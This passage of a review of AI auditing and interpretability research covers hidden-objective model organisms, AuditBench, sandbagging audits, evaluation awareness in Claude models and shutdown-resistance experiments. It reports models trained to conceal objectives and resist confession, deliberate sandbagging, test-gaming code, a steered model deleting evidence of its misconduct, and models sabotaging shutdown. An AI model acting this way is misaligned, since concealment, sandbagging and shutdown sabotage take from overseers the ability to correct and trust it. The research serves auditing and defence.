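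The SAE features looked just as convincing at the second stage, since some fired strongly for one name and hardly at all for others. Ablating one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average of 3.73. But when Munigety ablated fifteen of them together, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. More selective features also tended to have weaker causal effects (a correlation of −0.56), so choosing the features that are easiest to label would have been a poor way to find the ones that most affect the model's choice. These results come from one small model on one task, and the correlation may not be as strong elsewhere.

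At the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the prompts, and the attention head kept nearly all its effect. Ablating the features had much less effect than before, but a test of detection alone would have missed this change because the features often still fired for the right names.

Features that explain little can still be useful for monitoring. In the final stage, Munigety used them to flag wrong names in a hypothetical customer-service system and estimated that they would cut the cost of errors from $1,000 to about $9 per thousand queries. This estimate assumes a 2% error rate and a cost of $50 for each missed error.

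## The hidden-objective audit: a test with a known answer

A researcher who explains a language model's behaviour usually has nothing to check the explanation against, because nobody knows the true one. One solution is to use a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a particular trait. One group of researchers trains the model, another group tries to discover the trait, and the first group checks the answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cites one such exercise as a proxy task (a measurable stand-in for a larger goal) that tests understanding itself.

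That exercise was an audit at Anthropic, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

### Planting the objective

Reward models score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude with the objective of getting high scores from these models, even where people would prefer a different reply. To do this, they invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly had. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, these included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish, and to Python code with a non-standard style of variable name.

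Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and described the original's three stages of training:

1. The model learned from synthetic documents that described the biases.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught it to act on most of the biases and to hide its objective. The researchers left five biases out of this stage.
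3. Adversarial training taught it to resist attempts to extract a confession.

One of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to replies admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective was a way of pursuing it.

The five omitted biases help show whether the model had acquired an objective or only a list of habits. Its training documents described these biases, but training never rewarded it for acting on them. If it still acts on them, a general tendency to seek high reward-model scores explains this better than separate habits do. In the replication, a model that learned from pairs of better and worse replies did act on the omitted biases. A model that only imitated high-scoring replies did not, so the same documents can lead to a general objective or to something narrower.

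### What the four teams found

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and did not find the objective. Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on such audits.

This comparison does not show how much the teams gained from looking inside the model, because the three successful teams also had training data. But SAEs did help by revealing features that were active when the model seemed to be considering its objective, even on innocuous requests.

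Another method, which needed no access to activations, was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Adversarial training had taught the assistant, but not the simulated user, to keep the secret. The simulated user revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. The rate was 11.4% when the model completed a text about the assistant in the third person. Even at the lower rate, 250 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one revealing message. In the replication, however, Sheshadri and colleagues found that adversarial training brought both rates close to zero. These methods therefore seem to depend on gaps in how a model was trained to keep its secret.

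AI agents later attempted the same audit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a semantic search tool, which finds training documents by meaning, were both key to the agents' success. Search may help less in other audits, because this training data included documents describing the invented biases, and an auditor who found the right ones could read much of the answer. If a model learned to please reward models purely from the rewards it received, there would be no such documents to find.

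### Finding the objective and explaining an output

The answer key for this audit covers only what the researchers trained into the model, not how the model produced any particular reply. When the model adds chocolate to a recipe, it may be pursuing a high score, or it may have formed a habit of adding chocolate that no longer depends on the objective. A team could name the objective correctly without knowing which of these explains the reply.

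A researcher could help to separate these possibilities by telling the model that reward models no longer like chocolate. The model should then stop including chocolate if the objective drives the behaviour, but continue if the behaviour is a habit.

The replication shows how much decoding alone can reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues found an SAE feature that fired when their model acted on invented biases by adding country populations in brackets, recommending films or urging users to vote. The feature also fired on the synthetic documents. They suggest that the model had learned a common mechanism for these behaviours, which is plausible, but they did not test whether suppressing the feature stopped them. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who did not know the answer might have missed its significance.

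### Automated auditors

People can do an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can use them to measure how much each tool helps. Anthropic's investigator agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Much of this gain could come from repeated tries alone, since four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time. Anthropic cautions that it had used this audit while developing the agent, so the results may not carry over to other models.

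*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team trained each behaviour into some versions with example conversations and into others with documents that described it, then gave each version one of two kinds of adversarial training. The stricter kind, which penalised confessions directly, cut the confession rate from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents and from 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

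An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was correct, which is a generous standard.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
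| User sampling with a helper | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Forces the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, were useful mainly on the easier models. On models trained on documents and given the milder adversarial training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models with the stricter adversarial training, agents with white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat.

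Individual cases were more encouraging. Chat alone exposed one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 using SAEs and 14 using activation oracles. But prefilling with a helper exposed it in 15, so reading activations was not necessary even in this case.

These results depend on how well an agent uses a tool as well as on what the tool can reveal. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. SAEs revealed features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. These scores may therefore understate how much the white-box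 tools could help a more capable agent.

### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, but an auditor of a real model cannot assume this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included models with nothing to find. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during an evaluation. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the hidden ability existed. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

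The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two correctly. Coin flips would have got 2.5 right on average.

The probes did better than the black-box methods. They indicated deception in one sandbagger across many evaluation tasks, but odd habits such as double negatives also triggered them. The black-box methods performed poorly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model.

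Training on one correct answer to an evaluation question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models are not enough to estimate reliable error rates.

Auditors did much better against models that had not been trained in concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated agent to audit five models. The pair identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag the two innocent ones.

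### Are planted traits too easy to read?

The main objection to model organisms is that a planted trait may be much easier to read than one that emerges from ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 organisms, most of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

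*δ* = average of (*h*(organism) − *h*(original))

Training appears to have changed more than how an organism handles relevant prompts, because *δ* reflected the planted trait even on these unrelated passages. When the researchers translated *δ* into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the training topic. Steering with *δ* also made the topic appear in the model's output. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model with a planted love of cats offered a "cozy cat coffee".

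An agent that had these readings and could send five prompts to the models identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the readings managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the part of the organism's activation along *δ* with the original model's value. This worsened predictions on the organism's training data in all three models they tested, and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. The trace therefore looks like overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time.

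Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model organism may therefore be detecting the narrowness of the training, which would not help it find a trait that came from broader training. This might also explain why white-box tools in AuditBench did best on models trained on documents.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the choice of training method matters. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. To keep differences in readability from simply reflecting stronger quirks, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

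Readability still varied widely, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the one family where the researchers tried it, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original post-training data, usually produced some of the least readable organisms.

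The largest drop came from distillation, in which a clean model learns a quirk from an organism's outputs. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms but 16.3% in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the distilled models do not pick up the unnatural style of the original training data.

### Replies and proposed fixes

Planted traits can also be unrealistically hard to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, so it can't be caught in their written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being directly trained to might reason about it openly. Making a planted trait harder to read doesn't necessarily make it more realistic either, since nobody knows how readable natural traits are.

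*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that some organisms are hard to read because training has damaged them. The researchers measured the general knowledge and chat quality of 19 organisms from the *Lottery* study and tested them with the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words. The lens revealed more about the quirk in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and chat quality (0.61). With 19 organisms, these correlations are rough, and the training method could have affected both damage and readability. The results still count against the idea that greater realism always makes a trait harder to find.

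The proposed fixes partly conflict. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training. They found that adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces, though in one model it also weakened the planted false beliefs. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of each, which made activation oracles substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two and about as accurate in four. They recommend testing a tool on organisms trained by many methods, including distillation, and matching how strongly the organisms display the trait.

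Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default. They prefer training on pairs of better and worse replies, followed by averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *q W*(organism)

With *q* = 1 the organism is unchanged, and with *q* = 0 the planted trait is gone. Values in between weaken the trait and make the behaviour more normal.

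They also built organisms with biases that a medical model might pick up, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They tested these on two sets of cases that differed only in whether the trigger, here a female patient, was present. An organism passes if it gives the biased answer when the trigger is present but rarely when it is absent. This tests whether the trigger changes the model's answers, which auditors of the original hidden-objective model could not establish just by naming its objective.

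## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness: reading followed by intervention

The researchers who audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had no planted trait to check their findings against. As training went on, the model remarked more and more often that a safety test looked like a test, and models that make such remarks rarely go on to do anything harmful. The researchers worried that this good behaviour might depend on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and that the model could therefore behave worse in ordinary use.

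Researchers can discard the trials in which the model mentions a test and score the rest, but the remaining trials may include some that the model recognised as tests without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 describes how the researchers looked for this unspoken recognition and then intervened on it.

### Signs of recognition inside the model

The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Features related to fakery or fiction were among those whose activity rose most on several safety tests. A feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on a set of honeypots, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Little changed on ordinary training documents.

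The honeypot measurements covered only the prompts, so the features weren't just responding to the model's own remarks about tests. This is still only decoding, and the researchers had some choice about which features to emphasise. The ten that rose most on the honeypots included ones for colons in data files and for the end of polite requests, but the researchers concentrated on features whose meanings suggested an artificial situation.

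They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, by changing the scores that determine each next token:

score = score(4.5) + *α* × (score(4.5) − score(4))

Setting *α* = 0 gives Sonnet 4.5 itself. With *α* = 1, the exaggerated model described scenarios as tests more often and earlier than Sonnet 4.5 did, including in at least one case where Sonnet 4.5 had not done so at all. Anthropic takes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 recognises some tests it does not mention, although exaggerating a slight tendency could also create suspicion that the original model lacked.

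### A direction made from two sentences

To learn whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers needed directions to steer against. They made one by subtracting the activations at the end of two sentences that differ in a single word:

*v* = *h*("The following is a fictional scenario.") − *h*("The following is a real scenario.")

Much of what the sentences share, such as their grammar and the mention of a scenario, cancels out. The remainder should represent "fictional" as opposed to "real". The researchers then subtracted a multiple of *v* from the activation at every token:

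*h* → *h* − *αv*

Steering does more than remove an impression that the scenario is fictional. If an activation measures 3 along the direction, ablation would bring it to 0, but subtracting 5 takes it to −2. A steered model may therefore represent a scenario as more real than an actual conversation.

Three more pairs of prompts contrasted a hypothetical situation with the current one, a test with a conversation, and a mention of testing with no mention of it. Ten SAE features brought the total to 14 directions. The researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the one that changed behaviour most without garbling the text.

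### What steering changed

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 never took the misaligned action in 100 honeypot scenarios, and it wrote that it suspected a test in over 80% of them. Steering against any of the 14 directions made such remarks significantly less common. Steering against some directions also led to misaligned actions in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most settings produced a rate of 1–5% or none. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios.

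In one scenario, a compliance scan was about to expose the model's misconduct at a company, but the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to do this and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

Strong steering in any direction might have disrupted the model's judgement, so the researchers also steered along ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced the model's remarks about being tested by less than the chosen ones did, and produced no misaligned actions. For the SAE features, this is good evidence that the content of the direction matters. It is weaker evidence for the directions made from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not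 scale those to the same length, and some may have changed the model's activations more than the random features did. The sample is also small, so a rate of 1% or 2% means one or two replies. The 8–9% rate is the highest from 14 settings.

Steering had less effect on other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test and never misbehaved, and steering made it misbehave in only one or a few. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of them. In scenarios about financial crime, steering produced no misaligned actions. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Steering had more effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, sometimes making it behave worse than Sonnet 4. This suggests that later training also improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

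The highest figure, 8%, is the misalignment rate for an artificially altered model on scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, so it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's case for simple, practical methods, reads too much into this figure when it calls it a "more realistic" misalignment rate and suggests that the model was faking. Anthropic also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that grew during training, though it cautions that this does not rule deception out.

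### Belief, reminder or side effect

The experiment is evidence that something these directions carry affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't identify what. The simplest interpretation is that the model behaves better because it believes it is being tested. A parallel project makes this more plausible. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports training models to act differently under evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which added type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering it towards deployment made it add them less often. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so a loss of ethical restraint cannot explain that result. But researchers had deliberately made that model's behaviour depend on evaluation, which nobody did with Sonnet 4.5.

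Anthropic suspects a milder mechanism, in which recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. This fits how the steered model misbehaved in longer, automated audits, mostly by going along with harmful instructions rather than by pursuing goals of its own. In one audit, though, it trained a classifier on private user data marked "do not use", while writing that this violated policy. The model was evidently still aware of the rule, although it may have given it less weight.

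The misbehaviour could also be a side effect of steering, because a direction can represent more than its label suggests. The "truth vector" in the toy model, for example, worked only because it also contained the user's opinion. Anthropic thinks its directions are unlikely to mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, because the prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct. This is only moderately reassuring, because the feature for fake or suspicious content also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it might make a model worse at detecting wrongdoing, regardless of its evaluation awareness. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. When the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it did not discuss the deletion at all, which Anthropic says is unusual even for misbehaving models.

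A change in a behaviour's rate reveals little about what caused the change, as work on a later model illustrates. Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview with a feature for unsafe and risky code, in a task where the model tended to search for credentials it should not have used. Steering against the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered it and did the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the feature also reduced it, because the model refused the task as unsafe.

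Earlier research gives further reasons for caution. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which the effects of steering varied widely between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of those intended. The effect of a random control vector also depends on its strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector as long as the one for anger did not noticeably change the character of GPT-2-XL's text, but one ten times as long did. Models may also be able to detect the steering itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models trained to detect steering did so up to 95.5% of the time for concepts they had not seen in training, though Anthropic mentions no such training for Sonnet 4.5.

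Steering a direction may affect behaviour differently from the direction's normal activity. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers therefore collected ten unsteered replies to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model. Among replies that did not mention a test, the activity of four test-related features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Predictions from the prompts alone were weaker still. These features therefore account for little of the natural variation in behaviour.

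Anthropic also inferred that the feature for fake content had probably contributed to Sonnet 4.5's improvement by becoming more active during training, since suppressing it increased misbehaviour. Its later work on Mythos Preview suggests that this kind of inference is less safe. The causal effects of individual features in that model often changed over training, so the researchers could not attribute changes in behaviour simply to features becoming more or less active.

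### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would steer the model in scenarios it already takes to be real. If steering works by stopping the model from recognizing a test, it should change little in these scenarios. If misconduct rises anyway, steering probably has some other effect.

Researchers could also remove any ethical content from the direction. They would build a direction *e*, of length one, from prompts that contrast principled with unprincipled conduct, and subtract the part of *v* that lies along it:

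*v′* = *v* − (*v·e*)*e*

Finally, researchers could steer against the model's recognition that it is being evaluated while restating its principles in the prompt. If recognition matters only because it reminds the model of those principles, restating them should have the same effect.

| Experiment | If belief in a test matters | If the test acts as a reminder | If it is a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
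| Steer in scenarios the model takes to be real | Little change | Little change | Misconduct may rise |
| Steer with *v′* | Misconduct still rises | Misconduct still rises | Misconduct no longer rises, if *v* contained ethics |
| Steer and restate the principles | Misconduct still rises | Misconduct falls back | Either is possible |

Steering also reduced the model's remarks about tests, and writing such a remark may itself push the rest of a reply towards good behaviour. Researchers could check this by deleting the remarks from the model's reasoning without steering its activations. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results. In one, adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions; in another, it had at most small effects on open models' answers.

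The first experiment in the table requires knowing which scenarios a model represents as real. Much of the work in 2026 has been on determining this when the model's output doesn't mention it.

### Unspoken recognition in later models

A model can mention tests less often without having become worse at recognising them. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have earlier.

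Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the explanation Willison quotes, the company said it expected that the model had recognised throughout that it was being tested, without saying so, and that it did not trust the results to represent real situations.

Verbalisers can be used to look directly for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produced such signs on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations with users. A verbaliser might produce these signs because a prompt looks artificial, even if the model has not noticed this. In *Claude Knows When You're Testing It*, jeibros describes two checks that count somewhat against this explanation. The signal weakened when researchers rewrote the prompts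 to be more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they steered the model's evaluation awareness. The steering check is more informative, since more realistic prompts would also give the verbaliser fewer artificial cues to pick up.

In April 2026 Anthropic ran a verbaliser on automated audits of Mythos Preview, reading the activation just before each reply. The verbaliser found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, most of it unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, it found awareness in only seven. But a probe made from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, and it was unclear which was right.

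Anthropic also repeated the steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, with better controls. The random control directions now also came from pairs of prompts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Steering against evaluation awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Steering with the directions from neutral pairs had smaller or non-significant effects. This makes it less likely that just any steering would produce the increase, but it does not show whether steering against evaluation awareness changed what the model believed or removed a reminder.

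Anthropic likewise reported only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes significant awareness of evaluation and grading that the model did not always put into words.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes cases where a verbaliser indicated that the model took a situation for a test, and the model behaved well without mentioning it. In other cases, the model seemed to regard the environment as fake and to recognise that it was being offered a chance to take an unauthorised action, and it took the action. These cases came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they can't show how common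 either pattern is. They do suggest that a model that thinks it is being tested might be more careful because someone is checking, or less careful because the environment isn't real.

### Directions that steer better than they predict

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the direction separated real conversations from an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

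The "evaluation" direction was nearly useless for predicting which test prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was lower than for random directions. This may be partly because at least 93.9% of replies showed no sign of evaluation awareness, which left little to predict. Yet steering towards "evaluation" raised scores for mentioning a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model.

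The developers of the two Olmo models publish versions from several stages of training. In both models, the distinction between tests and conversations was already present before fine-tuning, and the effect of steering grew with each later stage. This fits Anthropic's view that Sonnet 4.5 may have been able to recognise tests early on, and that post-training made the recognition more prominent.

### A model organism that marks the tests it recognises

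To measure how well a tool detects unspoken evaluation awareness, researchers need to know when a model has it. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B. They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited examples to keep using the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

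The organism's use of the sign depends heavily on whether the prompt says it is being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it used the sign in 5.0% of answers by default, 94.3% when the prompt described an evaluation, and none when the prompt denied it. Without such a prompt, the organism mostly recognises exam questions. It marked 99.7% of answers on a general knowledge test, but only 0.2% in scenarios like those designed to elicit blackmail. It is therefore a better stand-in for a model that recognises exam questions than for Sonnet 4.5 in a honeypot scenario.

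The researchers used probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles to try to predict the sign from earlier activations. They built all three on the original Qwen so that the methods would contain no information about what the sign meant. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for the best version of each method just before the model began to reason.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
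|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, a benchmark for evaluation awareness | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, another set for evaluation awareness | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method did well on all four sets, and these figures overstate performance because they come from the best of many versions. The reasoning problems were also unusually easy, since the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. However, the organism may sometimes recognise a test only later, while reasoning, in which case an earlier activation would contain no evidence of that recognition. The researchers did not test natural language autoencoders, so the result is weak evidence about the tool behind Anthropic's figures.

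The best probe was trained on passages in which the original Qwen mentioned a test. Probes made from contrasting prompts, including one based on Anthropic's, had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56. But one of these weak probes gave the most effective direction for steering. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the use of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.2%.

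A possible explanation is that a direction made from explicit statements works much like telling the model it is being tested, while its own inferences from a question's style lie along other directions. If the same is true of Sonnet 4.5, steering against "fictional scenario" could change its behaviour without acting on the representation that normally leads it to treat a prompt as a possible test.

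## Shutdown resistance: a causal explanation without opening the model

The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 required access to its activations and still left several explanations open. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a fairly convincing causal explanation for a different behaviour, interference with a shutdown, by reading what a model wrote and then rewriting its instructions.

### Palisade's experiments

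Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that the computer they were running on would shut down. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

Palisade then added an instruction telling the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

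Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down cannot finish its problems. Palisade therefore tried clearer wordings, which reduced resistance. But codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

OpenAI does not show users its models' chains of thought, so Palisade asked the models afterwards to explain their behaviour. Many answers gave the need to complete the task as the reason, but some misreported the instructions, so the answers were weak evidence. Palisade also tested for a survival drive by warning models that they would never run again after the shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model tested, though Palisade thought the models probably recognised the warning as fiction. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers wrote that they mostly did not consider a survival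 drive a good explanation.

### A hypothesis from the chain of thought

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar environment that DeepMind's interpretability team built for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning the team could read. Requesting the next problem would trigger the shutdown, and the team counted an episode as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. If the model tried to save its work or submit its answers early, the team counted the episode as non-compliant. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

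When Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these episodes it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In a reply to a comment, the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may treat this as another puzzle.

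This suggested that Gemini had two instructions and no clear priority between them. The researchers tested the idea by changing the prompt and running 1,000 episodes with each version.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing a shutdown took priority over all other instructions | 100% |
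| The same, and that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, with 500 samples each. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that resistance also fell to zero in another version, where the prompt said that another model would take over and finish the task.

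Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that some resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified environment.

### Why changing the prompt can establish a cause

Because the supposed cause was in the prompt, the researchers could change it directly. The second and third rows of the table show the same model and problems with different instructions, and compliance is 16 percentage points higher in the third. The instructions therefore affected the behaviour, whatever computation lay between them. Self-repair, which complicates experiments on internal components, is not a problem here because the researchers wanted to measure the total effect of the wording.

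It is less clear which part of the wording mattered. The new instructions also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the 16 points may therefore reflect a misunderstanding about how to comply. Testing each addition separately would show how much each contributed.

The version with the shutdown at the end helps because it kept the original instructions and removed the conflict by changing the timing. But it also made the shutdown look less like a puzzle. Nanda's version with a second model seems more specific. The shutdown still interrupted Gemini but no longer kept the problems from being finished. If Gemini resisted only to get the problems solved, it should stop resisting in this version, and it did.

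The evidence against a survival drive is weaker. The researchers threatened to wipe the model only after telling it that shutdown took priority, and that instruction had already brought compliance to 100%. This shows that the instruction outweighed any preference for survival, but doesn't rule one out. Palisade warned models that they would never run again in a setting where they still resisted, so a weak preference could have had a visible effect. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible, but think the environment is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

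### How much the explanation covers

In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wordings in its own environment, where they worked less well than the team's wordings.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports figures from Palisade's later study of thirteen models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. With the instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, so the team's result of zero does not cover the model that resisted most often despite being told to allow shutdown.

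Thorstad considers these results poor evidence that a future model would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe, because Palisade studied one harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. That seems fair, but neither study could show that clear instructions would work with much higher stakes.

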